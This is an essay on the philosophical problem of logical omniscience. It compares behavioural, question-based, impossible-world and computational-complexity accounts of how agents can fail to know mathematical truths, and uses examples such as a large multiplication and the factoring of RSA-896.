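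## Whether behaviour can tell one mathematical truth from another

Garber and Pettigrew treat 1 + 1 = 2 and 384384 × 20201 = 7764941184 as separate claims, so on their accounts duck_master can be surer of the first than of the second. Some behavioural theories of belief rule this out, because they imply that anyone who believes one equation also believes the other.

Stalnaker set out the best-known theory of this kind in *Inquiry* (1984). On this theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were true. Someone who wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella acts in a way that suits the worlds in which it rains. The content of a belief is the set of worlds that the action suits, whatever words the agent would use, so the theory covers dogs and infants as well as adults. Stalnaker also required a belief to depend on the world. Bjerring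 and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that a believer is in a state that, under ideal conditions, they would be in only if the belief were true.

Every mathematical truth meets both requirements trivially. The product is 7764941184 in every possible world, so it is 7764941184 in any world that an action suits, and also whenever an agent is in any given state. By these requirements, every agent believes the right product, along with every other mathematical truth, and nobody believes a mathematical falsehood, because it is true in no possible world.

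People act on false mathematical beliefs. Someone who thinks that 13 × 17 is 211 will buy 211 tiles for a floor with 13 rows of 17 and end up ten short. Bjerring and Tang cite a similar example from the philosopher Hartry Field. A person who thinks it is possible to trisect a 60-degree angle with ruler and compass will reach for a compass, and a person who thinks that a certain map needs more than four colours will reach for coloured pencils. Neither belief is true in any possible world, so the theory gives both the same content and cannot describe the difference between them, even though an observer could tell them apart by what each person does.

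### Ignorance about language

Stalnaker replied that people who seem to be ignorant of mathematics are ignorant of what mathematical sentences mean. On this view, duck_master already believed on waking the one proposition that is true in every world, but didn't know that the sentence "384384 × 20201 = 7764941184" expresses it. What the sentence expresses depends on how people use language. If they wrote numbers in base twelve, for example, the same symbols would state something false. So the sentence is false in some possible worlds, and duck_master had not yet ruled those worlds out.

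This fits the answering and betting tests quite well, since examiners ask questions and state bets in words, but it fits other behaviour less well. Bjerring and Tang mention the philosopher Mark Jago's objection that a chess player who misses a winning strategy hardly seems to lack knowledge of a language.

The multiplication example raises a more serious problem, because duck_master knew what each digit means, how its position changes its value, and how to multiply and add. The sentence is true in every possible world where the notation works as duck_master knew it does. So if knowledge of language is closed under logical consequence, duck_master knew the sentence was true before doing the calculation.

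Stalnaker noticed this problem himself. Someone may know that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. By closure, they would also know that every theorem expresses a truth, but Stalnaker wrote that he of course knew "no such thing".

Stalnaker's solution was to divide the mind into several belief states, each of which guides action in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, but different beliefs could guide him on different occasions. An agent knows something if at least one of its belief states includes it, so it can know two premises without knowing what follows from them together.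 Deduction then consists in combining the separate states. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis that defends Stalnaker's solution, calls this integration.

Bjerring and Tang reply that omniscience returns inside each belief state. If a state includes some premises and the rules for reasoning from them, it also includes everything that follows by those rules. Even two premises and a few rules lead to conclusions far too complicated for people to recognize. In the multiplication case, a state that included the times tables, the meaning of the numerals, and the rules for carrying would include every product.

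Stalnaker could avoid this result by putting even these few rules in separate belief states. But a mind divided that finely might never draw the simplest conclusions, and a pupil who recites the times tables and immediately explains carrying seems to hold all the rules in one belief state. Alternatively, the pupil might know a rule in general without knowing that it applies to the digits on the page. Bjerring and Tang find it hard to see how someone who understands both the rule and the sentences could fail to know that it applies.

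### Knowledge as freedom to act

Scott Garrabrant's essay "Knowledge is Freedom" proposes a different behavioural definition, on which an agent knows a fact if it is free to make its behaviour depend on that fact. This definition has the same difficulty with mathematics.

Suppose an agent can press a red button or a green one. A *policy* assigns a button to each possible environment. If the agent is in a room without windows, it can follow the policy "always red" or "always green", but not "red if the sky is blue, otherwise green", so it doesn't know whether the sky is blue. If the room had a window, the agent could follow all three policies, and it would know.

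In general, a fact is a function *φ* that assigns a value to each environment. Suppose we choose an available policy *p<sub>v</sub>* for each value *v*, and combine them into one policy that does in each environment *e* what *p<sub>φ(e)</sub>* would do there. The agent knows the fact if this combined policy is available for every choice of the policies *p<sub>v</sub>*. In Garrabrant's terms, the agent's set of available policies is closed under branching on the fact.

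If the fact has the same value, *k*, in every environment, the combined policy always does what *p<sub>k</sub>* would do. It is therefore the same policy as *p<sub>k</sub>*, which was already available. So every agent knows every fact that doesn't vary, including the value of 384384 × 20201.

For example, suppose a safe opens when someone types in this product. The policy "type 7764941184" opens it in every environment, and duck_master is physically able to type those ten digits. The definition can count this policy as available even if duck_master does not know which digits to type. Garrabrant admits he is confused about what it means to say that an agent "could" follow a policy.

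Garrabrant noticed that an agent with only one possible action would know everything, because it has no other policies to combine. A commenter suggested also requiring that the agent be able to act differently when the fact has different values. For a fact that never varies, the result depends on which values we list. If we list only 7764941184, there are no two values to tell apart, so everyone still knows the product. If we also list other numbers, the agent would have to act differently in environments where one of them is the product. No such environments exist, so nobody could know the product, even with a calculator.

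Garrabrant also describes several kinds of partial knowledge. Sometimes an agent learns a fact only after its first action, or only if it chooses a particular first action. Multiplication is most like the case where the agent must spend its own time and effort to get information. Suppose a machine picks 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random and prints a long calculation whose answer is that number. The agent must then press red or green. It has time to work out whether the number is even, or whether it is greater than 2, but not both.

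A policy assigns one of the two buttons to each of the four numbers, so there are 16 policies. An agent that can only tell odd from even can follow four of them: always red, always green, red for even numbers only, and red for odd numbers only. The agent that chooses what to work out can follow these four and also "red only above 2" and "green only above 2". It has more options, yet it does not fully know whether the number is even. It can't follow the policy "if the number is odd, press red; if it is even, press red only above 2", because it would have to work out both whether the number is even and whether it is above 2.

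This describes limited time well. With ten minutes and a pencil, duck_master may be able to work out either of two products but not both. However, the example works only because the machine could have picked a different number. If the answer is fixed, then by the definition the agent already knows it and has no reason to spend time on the calculation.

In the discussion of the essay, Garrabrant agreed that the environments should represent what is possible as far as the agent can tell. The product would then have different values in different environments until a calculation ruled out all but one value. The agent would again have a reason to calculate, but some of these environments would be mathematically impossible.

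### One mind with many sets of credences

Elga and Rayo combine Stalnaker's divided mind with credences. They represent an agent by an *access table*, which lists conditions in which the agent might make a choice and gives a separate set of credences for each. In each condition, the agent should do whatever has the highest expected value according to those credences.

Before using the calculator, duck_master might have had this access table for the sentence "384384 × 20201 = 7764941184":

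| Condition | Credence | Fair price of a $1,000 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the equation as a whole | 0.6 | $600 |
| Attending to the last digits | 0.94 | $940 |
| Holding the whole multiplication in mind | 1 | $1,000 |

Each row obeys the laws of probability, and the only worlds in the model are possible ones. A credence of 0.6 is still allowed because Elga and Rayo keep Stalnaker's idea that the symbols could have meant something else. On their view, an agent's beliefs depend on the whole table and not on any one row, so a credence below 1 in the first row doesn't mean that duck_master had doubts about how numerals work.

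The agent also has to be competent at simple logic. Call a sentence *salient* if the agent is attending to it in particular. The condition that Elga and Rayo impose is that, for any salient sentences *A* and *B*, the agent is certain of the following:

- "Not *A*" is true exactly when *A* is not.
- "*A* and *B*" is true exactly when both are.
- "*A* or *B*" is true exactly when at least one is.

This prevents someone attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy" from being surer that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But it doesn't make all logical information available at once, because a person can attend to a long sentence without attending to each of its parts.

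In their main example, Moriarty has an associate offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. With *S* for "it is sunny" and *W* for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((*S* and not *W*) or *S*) and (not (*W* and *S*) and ((*S* and *W*) or *W*))

At first only the whole sentence is salient. Suppose Watson gives it a credence of 0.2. The bet then seems to be worth £20, and he expects to gain £15. But if he attends to the parts one at a time, he learns something at each step:

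1. "*S* and not *W*" is true exactly when *S* is true and *W* is false.
2. "(*S* and not *W*) or *S*" is therefore true exactly when *S* is.
3. Similarly, "(*S* and *W*) or *W*" is true exactly when *W* is.
4. The remaining part says that *S* and *W* are not both true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction.

Each time new sentences become salient, the credences in every row of the table are updated on the information those sentences make available. By the end, the sentence has a credence of 0 in every row, and Watson declines the bet.

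Elga and Rayo treat the decision to think as one more choice. If Watson expects thinking to settle whether the sentence is true, he sees a 20% chance of gaining £95 and an 80% chance of declining the bet. Thinking first is therefore worth £19 to him, £4 more than accepting at once. The same rule applies at each step of his thinking, so attending to a new part of the sentence will usually be worth more than going back over an old one or dwelling on a childhood memory.

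Some predictions of this part of the model are too demanding. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gives an example about a card from a shuffled pack. A player thinks the chance of an ace is 4/52, the chance of a heart is 13/52, and the chance of the ace of hearts is 1/52. The model requires the player to give "an ace or a heart" a credence of exactly 16/52 as soon as "an ace" and "a heart" are both salient. Many sensible people would need a moment to work this out. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simple model.

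The conditions in the table are a bigger problem. If the table had a separate row for every occasion, it would only record what the agent does. Elga and Rayo want conditions detailed enough to capture the agent's behaviour but general enough to describe it systematically. They give no rule for finding such conditions, and Schwarz doubts that there is a simple, systematic account of which information people can access. So the model can predict what Watson will do once we know what he is attending to, but we need another way to find that out.

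### Beliefs as answers to questions

In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) also objects that Elga and Rayo leave the conditions independent of what the agent believes. We can ordinarily predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires. If Mary thinks that eating beans every day will keep her healthy, and she wants to be healthy, we expect her to eat beans every day, not just on days when something happens to bring out the belief. Hoek wants a theory that still makes such predictions but also explains why people sometimes fail to use what they know.

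In one of Hoek's examples, Juliet finds a smudged message with a phone number ending in 6300. She recognizes the number as Romeo's and goes to his house. When nobody answers the door, she tries to call him from a phone booth but can't remember the last four digits. According to Hoek, her belief answers the question "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not the question "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" A belief guides action only when the agent faces the question it answers.

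The philosopher Seth Yalcin had already treated belief as relative to questions. A *question* divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Hoek adds an account of which questions a decision raises. Suppose a guest is choosing a wine to take to dinner, and the value of each wine depends only on whether the host serves chicken, beef or herring. If we group the worlds by what is for dinner, each wine has the same value in every world in a group. The choice therefore raises the question "What's for dinner?", and the guest will act on any answer they have to it.

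Stalnaker considered a question-based theory in "The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I" (1991) but rejected it because he wanted to explain action in general, not just the behaviour of "expert systems and people who staff information booths". The same objection applies to the answering test, which covers only what agents say in reply to questions. Hoek responds that every decision involves questions, even when nobody asks one.

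This repair predicts behaviour better than an access table does, because the payoffs of a decision determine which questions it raises. An observer who knows what Juliet is trying to do can work out before she acts which of her beliefs will guide her. However, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024) argue in *Idle Questions* that Hoek ties belief to action too rigidly. Kate seems to be an example. She told a friend the date of the queen's death a few hours before her history exam, but she panicked in the exam and couldn't recall it when the same question came up.

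Kipper and colleagues also argue that Hoek's theory has omniscience problems much like those it was meant to solve. Arithmetic provides a simple example. The question "What is 384384 × 20201?" should group together worlds where the product is the same. The product is the same in every world, so there is only one group, and the question has only one possible answer. The same is true of "What is 1 + 1?", so in this model the two are the same question, and anyone who can answer one can answer the other. The theory also predicts that duck_master would open the safe at the first attempt, since typing the right number works in every possible world.

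To get a better prediction, we could replace the question about numbers with one about symbols, such as "Which numeral names the product?" The answer varies between worlds, as the spelling of a word does. But duck_master knew how the symbols work, so we would again have to explain how someone can know how they work without knowing what follows from it.

### Belief states as choices

Parikh identifies a belief state with the choices an agent makes, rather than with a set of possible worlds. These choices include actions such as taking an umbrella and, for agents with a language, saying "Yes" when asked "Do you think it is raining?" The two usually go together, but someone may say that it is raining and still leave the umbrella behind because they are insincere or confused, or because they like getting wet.

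In one of Parikh's two notions of belief, an agent *e-believes* a sentence if it is true in every relevant world in which the agent's current plan would work. For example, a dog digging for a bone e-believes that there is a bone in that spot. This notion has the same problem with mathematics as Stalnaker's. The product 384384 × 20201 is 7764941184 in every world, so the dog e-believes that too. Parikh accepts that animals, oddly, "do not suffer from a lack of logical omniscience".

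The other notion, *i-belief*, applies only to agents with a language. Such an agent has a stock of sentences it accepts. Suppose it plans to do one thing if a sentence is true and another if it is false. It first looks for the sentence in its stock. If the sentence isn't there, the agent may try to derive it with whatever time and energy it has. The agent i-believes the sentence if it then does the first thing. For instance, Lois Lane plans to ask Clark Kent about dinner if she sees him. When she sees Superman on her balcony, she says nothing about dinner, because "I am seeing Clark Kent" is not in her stock.

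Before using the calculator, duck_master would have said "Not sure" about the product. In Parikh's terms, their belief state was incomplete because they failed to endorse something that followed from what they endorsed. If they had said "No", it would also have been incoherent.

Deduction changes the belief state without new information from outside. In Parikh's example, Jane is about to go out without an umbrella when she remembers seeing Jack come in with a wet one. She concludes that it must be raining and takes an umbrella. Multiplying adds "384384 × 20201 = 7764941184" to duck_master's stock of sentences and changes the price at which they would sell a ticket. Deduction can also lead people to drop a belief, as when Meno's slave boy gave up the idea that doubling the sides of a square doubles its area.

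In logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Someone who endorsed a sentence, its negation and everything that followed from them would have to agree that pigs fly. Parikh points out that most of us avoid this because our beliefs are incomplete as well as incoherent.

This account can describe any pattern of answers, but it predicts little, because it doesn't determine which deduction, if any, an agent will make next. Parikh thinks that this depends more on the person's habits than on how far the conclusion is from the premises. A bartender who sees a customer sit down at the bar knows that the customer wants a drink. But a husband whose wife tells him about a doctor's appointment at 2:30 may not realize that she can't pick up their daughter at 3.

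Parikh expects people to learn some logic over time, because they lose money or comfort when their choices are incoherent. He also assumes that people will usually give the same answer if asked again, which is why we say that someone knows the earth goes round the sun even while brushing their teeth. These predictions are reasonable, but they come from general experience of people and not from the definition of a belief state.

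### Worlds in which the sum comes out differently

If the product is the same in every possible world, one solution is to add impossible worlds where it is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of such worlds, including ways things could not have been and worlds where the laws of logic fail. Hintikka used impossible worlds to avoid logical omniscience. Pettigrew in effect does the same, and treats multiplying as a way to rule out the worlds with other products. This explanation does not require duck_master to have been ignorant about language.

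The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to include. Someone who can reason at all should rule out a world in which it is raining and not raining, but may fail to rule out one that contains a well-hidden contradiction. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring calls the first kind of contradiction *blatant* and the second *subtle*. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if at most one step of reasoning leads from it to some sentence and its negation, and subtly inconsistent if reaching the contradiction takes more steps.

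An ideal model of ordinary reasoners would include subtly impossible worlds and exclude blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring proves that this can't be done if every world is complete, meaning that it contains either each sentence or its negation. An example shows why. Suppose a world contains these four sentences:

- *A*
- *B*
- If *A*, then (if *B*, then *C*)
- Not *C*

These sentences are subtly inconsistent, because it takes two steps to derive *C*. But a complete world must also contain either "if *B*, then *C*" or its negation. If it contains "if *B*, then *C*", then *C* follows from that and *B* in one step, contradicting "not *C*". If it contains the negation, then "if *B*, then *C*" follows from *A* and the third sentence in one step, contradicting the negation. Either way, the world is blatantly impossible.

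The general proof uses the same idea. If a complete world follows the basic rules for "not" and "if" everywhere, then some row of a truth table makes true exactly the sentences it contains, so the world is logically possible. Every impossible world therefore breaks one of these rules somewhere, and a single step of reasoning is enough to show this. Removing all such worlds leaves only possible ones and makes the agent omniscient, but if we keep them all, the agent need not draw even the simplest conclusions.

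Bjerring proves this for the logic of "not" and "if", but something similar happens in multiplication. Suppose that in some world 384384 × 20201 is 7764941194. If the world also settles every line of the long multiplication, either one line contains a simple mistake, such as 8 + 4 = 13, or the lines add up to 7764941184 and the world contains two different answers.

One possible reply to this argument is that a contradiction may take one step to expose but a long time to find. If a 300-page calculation has one wrong digit, anyone who checks the right line will see the mistake, but nobody can tell at a glance which line that is. A competent reasoner who hasn't yet found the fault could therefore leave open a world that is blatantly impossible in Bjerring's sense. This reply weakens the claim that ordinary reasoners always rule out such worlds, but it doesn't settle which ones they will rule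 out.

Bjerring leaves open using incomplete worlds instead. Such a world might contain the wrong product without settling the lines of the multiplication. But if worlds may leave too much unsettled, they need not contain even obvious truths such as "if it is raining, it is raining", and the agent becomes incompetent again. Anyone using incomplete worlds would therefore have to specify how much a world may leave out.

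If the model allows any set of sentences to count as a world, it only records behaviour, because we can choose worlds that make known exactly the sentences an agent accepts. The model can even treat "it is sunny and windy" and "it is windy and sunny" as unrelated claims. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, criticize existing models with impossible worlds and propose one that describes how beliefs change as an agent reasons. A model like this can make predictions if we know which steps the agent can take and how many it has time for. For instance, it could predict that duck_master could not state the product after one line of the multiplication but could after adding up all the lines.

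## Knowing as having a fast method for a family of questions

As of December 2026, the largest known prime number is 2<sup>136,279,841</sup> − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. GIMPS (2024), the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, announced it in October 2024. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what it means to call such a number "known". He used the record in 2011, 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1, but the same question applies to the current one.

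To know a prime, it seems to be enough to have an expression that picks out exactly one number and a proof that this number is prime. Printing its digits can't be necessary. If mathematicians had a value of *k* and a proof that 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 is prime, most of them would call it a known prime even if all the computer memory on Earth could not hold its digits.

But then anyone could break the record with the expression "the first prime larger than 2<sup>136,279,841</sup> − 1". It picks out exactly one number, which is prime by definition. A program that tests each larger number in turn is certain to find it, because there is a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double. Yet nobody would say that we know this number, which we can call the next prime.

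One difference is that people can easily say more about the record prime than about the next prime. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 136,279,841 is one more than a multiple of 4, 2 raised to that power ends in 2, so the record prime, which is one less, ends in 1. The next prime could end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and there is no comparable shortcut for finding out which.

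Aaronson suggests that we know the record prime because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 for any *k*. In binary, the number is just *k* ones in a row. He knew of no method that provably finds the first prime after 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 at a similar speed. Near the record prime, about one number in 94 million is prime, so a search would probably succeed after tens of millions of tests, but the gap before the next prime might be unusually long.

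Cramér's conjecture implies that the gap after a prime with *n* binary digits is never more than roughly *n*², which is about 19 quadrillion for the record prime. Aaronson points out that if someone proved this conjecture, searching would count as a fast method and the next prime would become known by his standard. This would be odd, because nobody would have learned any of its digits. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough, because it would limit the gap only to about *n* × 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>, which for the record prime is a number with about 20 million digits.

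### What counts as fast

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the question, usually measured by its number of digits, *n*. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, because it multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. Doubling the number of digits therefore quadruples the work. When factoring a number by trying every divisor up to its square root, the work grows much faster, increasing tenfold with every two extra digits.

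A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Computer scientists generally call such methods efficient and exponential-time methods inefficient. Aaronson compares this gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. For factoring, he cites the number field sieve, whose number of steps is roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. That is far fewer steps than trying every divisor, but the number still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

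Unlike a ten-second limit on answers, this standard doesn't depend on how fast a particular computer is, or on most choices about how to write the numbers down. A fast method that uses another fast method as one of its steps is still fast. However, the standard can mislead in particular cases. A method that takes *n*<sup>10,000</sup> steps counts as fast and one that takes 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup> steps counts as slow, although the second would be much quicker in practice. Aaronson's defence is that the methods people actually find are rarely like this.

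### Methods instead of single answers

Aaronson suggests that when we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we are asking whether they have an internal algorithm that can answer a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable amount of time. On his view, much of what we call knowledge is of this kind, and only a small part is knowing whether individual propositions are true.

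Defining knowledge as having a fast method for a family of questions resolves Stalnaker's puzzle about 1591. Checking that 43 × 37 is 1591 is a multiplication question, and finding the prime factors of 1591 is a factoring question. Someone can have a fast method for multiplication without having one for factoring. The proposal resembles the algorithmic knowledge that Halpern and Pucella describe, but here the algorithm has to cover an infinite family of questions, so a stored list of answers isn't enough.

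Aaronson also applies the idea to a four-year-old who has never heard that addition is commutative. She won't expect a stack of books to get taller when someone changes their order. She might have an algorithm that lets her answer "true" to any particular statement of the form *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* without looking at the numbers. She has no method yet for statements about all numbers at once, so she still has to learn the general law.

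### Cobham's rules

Knowing how to compute things might lead to a new kind of omniscience. If an agent can quickly compute two functions, it can presumably also compute their sum. With enough rules like this, the agent might be able to compute anything.

In 1965, Alan Cobham found a set of rules that does not have this result. They concern functions that take whole numbers and return whole numbers. In the version that Aaronson gives, the rules are roughly these:

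1. A function is efficiently computable if it always returns the same value, or if it returns zero for all but finitely many inputs.
2. If two functions are efficiently computable, so is the function that returns both of their results as a pair.
3. If two functions are efficiently computable, so is the function that applies one to the result of the other.
4. Some basic operations are efficiently computable: adding, multiplying, counting a number's binary digits, reading or flipping one of those digits, taking a pair apart, and turning an *n*-digit number into one with about *n*² digits.
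5. If a function is efficiently computable and never returns a number longer than its input, an agent can also efficiently apply it over and over, about as many times as some number *k* has binary digits.

The efficiently computable functions are those that these rules generate. They turn out to be exactly the functions that a computer can compute in polynomial time.

The third rule illustrates why the rules don't generate everything. Suppose one function takes *n*³ steps, so its result has at most about *n*³ digits, and a second function takes as many steps as the square of its input's length. Applying the second function to the first one's result takes at most about *n*⁶ steps, which is a higher power of *n* but still a fixed one.

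Repetition can make numbers much longer. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so squaring a two-digit number 100 times in a row could produce more than 10<sup>30</sup> digits. The fifth rule prevents this by applying only to functions whose results are no longer than their inputs and by limiting the number of repetitions to the length of *k*. The other rules can stretch *n* digits to *n*², then *n*⁴, then *n*⁸, but any one definition can do this only a fixed number of times, so the length grows more slowly than 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Cobham's basic operations also leave out raising one number to the power of another, because doing this with two 20-digit numbers would produce more than 10<sup>20</sup> digits.

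So an agent could know how to compute everything the rules allow and still be unable to do many things. For example, it would have no method for playing perfect chess on boards of every size, because computer scientists have proved that this takes more than polynomial time. Aaronson also argues more generally that rules like these must leave out almost all functions on the whole numbers, because there are more such functions than definitions anyone could write down. This argument is correct, but we can't use it to tell whether the rules leave out a particular function we care about, and nobody has proved that they leave out factoring.

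Aaronson acknowledges that Cobham's limit on length and stretching operation seem to bring in polynomial time "through the back door", but notes that other researchers found more natural definitions of the same functions in the 1990s.

### A product whose factors took years to find

Many websites and banks use RSA encryption, which is secure only if attackers cannot factor certain large numbers. *New RSA number factored* describes the RSA numbers, which are challenge problems for measuring how hard such factoring is. One of them, RSA-896, has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. Its prime factors were fixed from the start, but the number was public for years before anyone announced them.

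Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the number of that name with Claude on September 19, 2026, and gives both primes in full. Each has 135 digits. One begins with 6366 and ends with 919, and the other begins with 6472 and ends with 489. A reader can quickly check the last three digits of the product, much as duck_master could have checked the last digit. 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A full check by the school method needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which a patient person could do in a few days.

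Finding the factors was much harder. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

The difference between the work of checking factors and the work of finding them grows quickly with the size of the number. For RSA-2048, a challenge number with 2,048 binary digits, checking the factors by the school method would take about five times as much work as for RSA-896. The standard estimate of the number field sieve's running time implies that finding them would take about 35 billion times as much. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says that non-quantum computers still cannot factor RSA-2048. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit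 RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that new techniques have made 1,024-bit keys easier to attack but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

Aaronson's proposal explains well why people could have RSA-896 in front of them for so long without knowing its factors, but it does not describe well what Weis learned. After the calculation, Weis could answer one more question but still had only a slow method for the family as a whole.

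Cobham's rules don't reflect this change either. For example, one function returns the smaller factor of RSA-896 when given RSA-896, and zero for every other input. By the first rule, this function was always efficiently computable, but before September 2026 nobody could say which function it was.

### Omniscience about algorithms

Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal. One is that it may only move the problem of logical omniscience elsewhere. If an agent already knows how to compute everything that Cobham's rules allow, it is hard to see how it could ever learn a new algorithm. For example, no one found a method that provably tests whether a number is prime in polynomial time until 2002, but under the proposal, an agent who had mastered Cobham's rules would already have known how to do this.

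He replies that people can have a latent ability without knowing it. They may not know a suitable algorithm, or they may know one without realizing what it does. He accepts that a full theory would have to explain how people know things about algorithms without being omniscient about them. But he thinks the proposal is progress, because it already explains some kinds of ignorance. For example, someone may be unable to factor a large number because no fast method exists, rather than because they have overlooked one.

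A search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973 is an example of how someone could have a fast algorithm without realizing it. To factor a number, the method goes through a numbered list of all possible programs, giving the first program half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Whenever a program prints two numbers, the method multiplies them to check whether they are the factors. If the 50th program is a fast factoring method, the search takes at most about 2<sup>50</sup> times as long as that program, apart from the time for checking. That factor is huge, but it doesn't grow with the size of the number. So if a fast factoring method exists, anyone who understands this search already has a factoring method that runs in polynomial time.

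This supports Aaronson's distinction between having an ability and knowing that one has it, but it also shows how much the reply leaves unexplained. The question of whether Levin's search factors numbers in polynomial time has a definite answer, and people are ignorant of it in much the same way as they were ignorant of the factors of RSA-896. The explanation that no fast method exists avoids this problem, but nobody has proved it.

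### One question in many families

Another objection is that the same question belongs to many families. Aaronson's example is "Is 432,150 composite?", which asks whether the number has factors other than 1 and itself. People find this very hard to answer for large numbers in general, but very easy for those that end in 0. We would expect someone to know that 432,150 is composite if they noticed the final 0, but perhaps not otherwise.

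Aaronson therefore adds a condition. To know the answer to a question, an agent must have a fast algorithm for some family of questions that includes it, and must also recognize that the question belongs to that family. Someone who doesn't notice the 0 might still qualify as knowing the answer by adding up the digits, which come to 15, and using the rule for divisibility by 3.

The second part of this condition keeps trivial algorithms from counting as knowledge. Consider the family of questions of the form "Is *N* composite?" in which *N* really is composite. A very fast algorithm answers all of them correctly by always saying "yes." This doesn't mean that everyone knows which numbers are composite, because to recognize that a number belongs to the family, they would already have to know that it is composite. Aaronson's condition gives the right result here, but only by relying on whether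 the agent knows another single fact, that the question belongs to the family. This does little harm when anyone can see the relevant fact, such as that a number ends in 0. It matters more when a mathematician fails to notice that a seemingly hard problem is really an easy one, because then most of the difficulty lies in recognizing the family.

The condition also implies that duck_master knew too much. On waking, duck_master had a fast multiplication algorithm and would have immediately recognized 384384 × 20201 as a multiplication problem, so by this standard they already knew the product.

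We could avoid this by requiring an algorithm that is fast for a person working without help. Aaronson is unsure what people can do under those conditions. He doubts they can efficiently solve even every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, and he asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer is not. The boundary of a person's own memory is also unclear. He cites Drucker, who showed how people can use a collection of stock photographs as extra memory for mental arithmetic. An examiner testing for a fast method therefore still has to choose which tools to allow.

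### Chess, Goldbach and other single questions

The remaining objection is that some questions come in only one size. Complexity theory can explain why nobody knows how to play perfect chess on boards of every size. But people play on a board with 64 squares, and Aaronson estimates that perfect play on it would take about 10<sup>60</sup> steps. Because that number is fixed, Cobham's rules count the computation as efficient, so they can't explain why someone who knows the rules of chess doesn't also know the best first move.

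Aaronson answers that any claim about growth can fail to apply to a particular case if the fixed numbers are extreme enough. In his experience this is uncommon, so he thinks we should assume that growth explains the difficulty until someone shows otherwise. He also says that philosophers should look into why this assumption works so well. It works for RSA-896, where the factors were hard to find and easy to check, as the growth rates suggest. Chess has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve larger boards, which is that nobody can carry out 10<sup>60</sup> steps.

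But the number of steps depends on the method, and a program that already stores the best first move needs only one step. Parikh made this point about Goldbach's conjecture in 2007, four years before Aaronson's essay. If the conjecture is true, some sound system has it as an axiom. Parikh concluded that for single questions, the appeal to complexity "misses the issue". Aaronson's proposal doesn't really contradict this, since any finite list of answers also counts as easy to compute under Cobham's first rule.

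One could respond by finding a family of questions that includes Goldbach's conjecture. In 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about deciding whether a given statement has a proof with at most *n* symbols. A computer could try every string of *n* binary symbols, but there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them. Aaronson notes that for *n* = 1,000, trying them all would take longer than the universe will last in anything like its present form. Gödel asked whether there might be a much faster method.

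His question is now part of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In 2011, Aaronson wrote that essentially all complexity theorists assumed that the answer was no. If they were right, there is no fast general method for finding proofs, and we should expect people to be ignorant of many theorems, including some with fairly short proofs.

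This is a good explanation of why mathematics is hard in general, but it doesn't answer Parikh. If someone proves the Riemann hypothesis, it will still belong to the same family of questions, and the family will be no easier. The explanation therefore can't account for why people know one theorem and not another. However, the one-line proof in Parikh's example wouldn't give anyone knowledge either. Someone who adopts Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom can derive it immediately, but this gives them no reason to think it is true.

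Aaronson says he has "no idea" whether a satisfying solution to the problem of logical omniscience is possible. He thinks complexity theory handles one extreme case well, in which the questions get larger without limit. He compares this to physics, where researchers may understand a phenomenon in an extreme case, such as a black hole, before they understand it in general.

### Measuring knowledge claims against proofs

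In "Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity" (2006), the logicians Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets used complexity to test formal theories of knowledge, rather than to ask what an agent can compute. A theory passes their test if, whenever it proves a claim of the form "the agent knows *F*", it also has a proof of *F* whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the claim. They call a theory logically omniscient if it fails.

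Under this test, a short claim shouldn't credit an agent with knowledge that takes an enormous amount of reasoning to establish. The usual theory's rule of generalization implies that the agent knows every theorem, and "the agent knows *F*" is only slightly longer than *F*. The theory therefore passes only if every theorem has a reasonably short proof. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that it fails, but their conclusion depends on a common, unproven assumption in complexity theory.

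There is firmer evidence about more limited methods of proof. One example uses the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. For any particular number of holes, one can write this fact as a long formula in propositional logic. Aaronson reports that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to prove these formulas, even though a person can see the general reason immediately.

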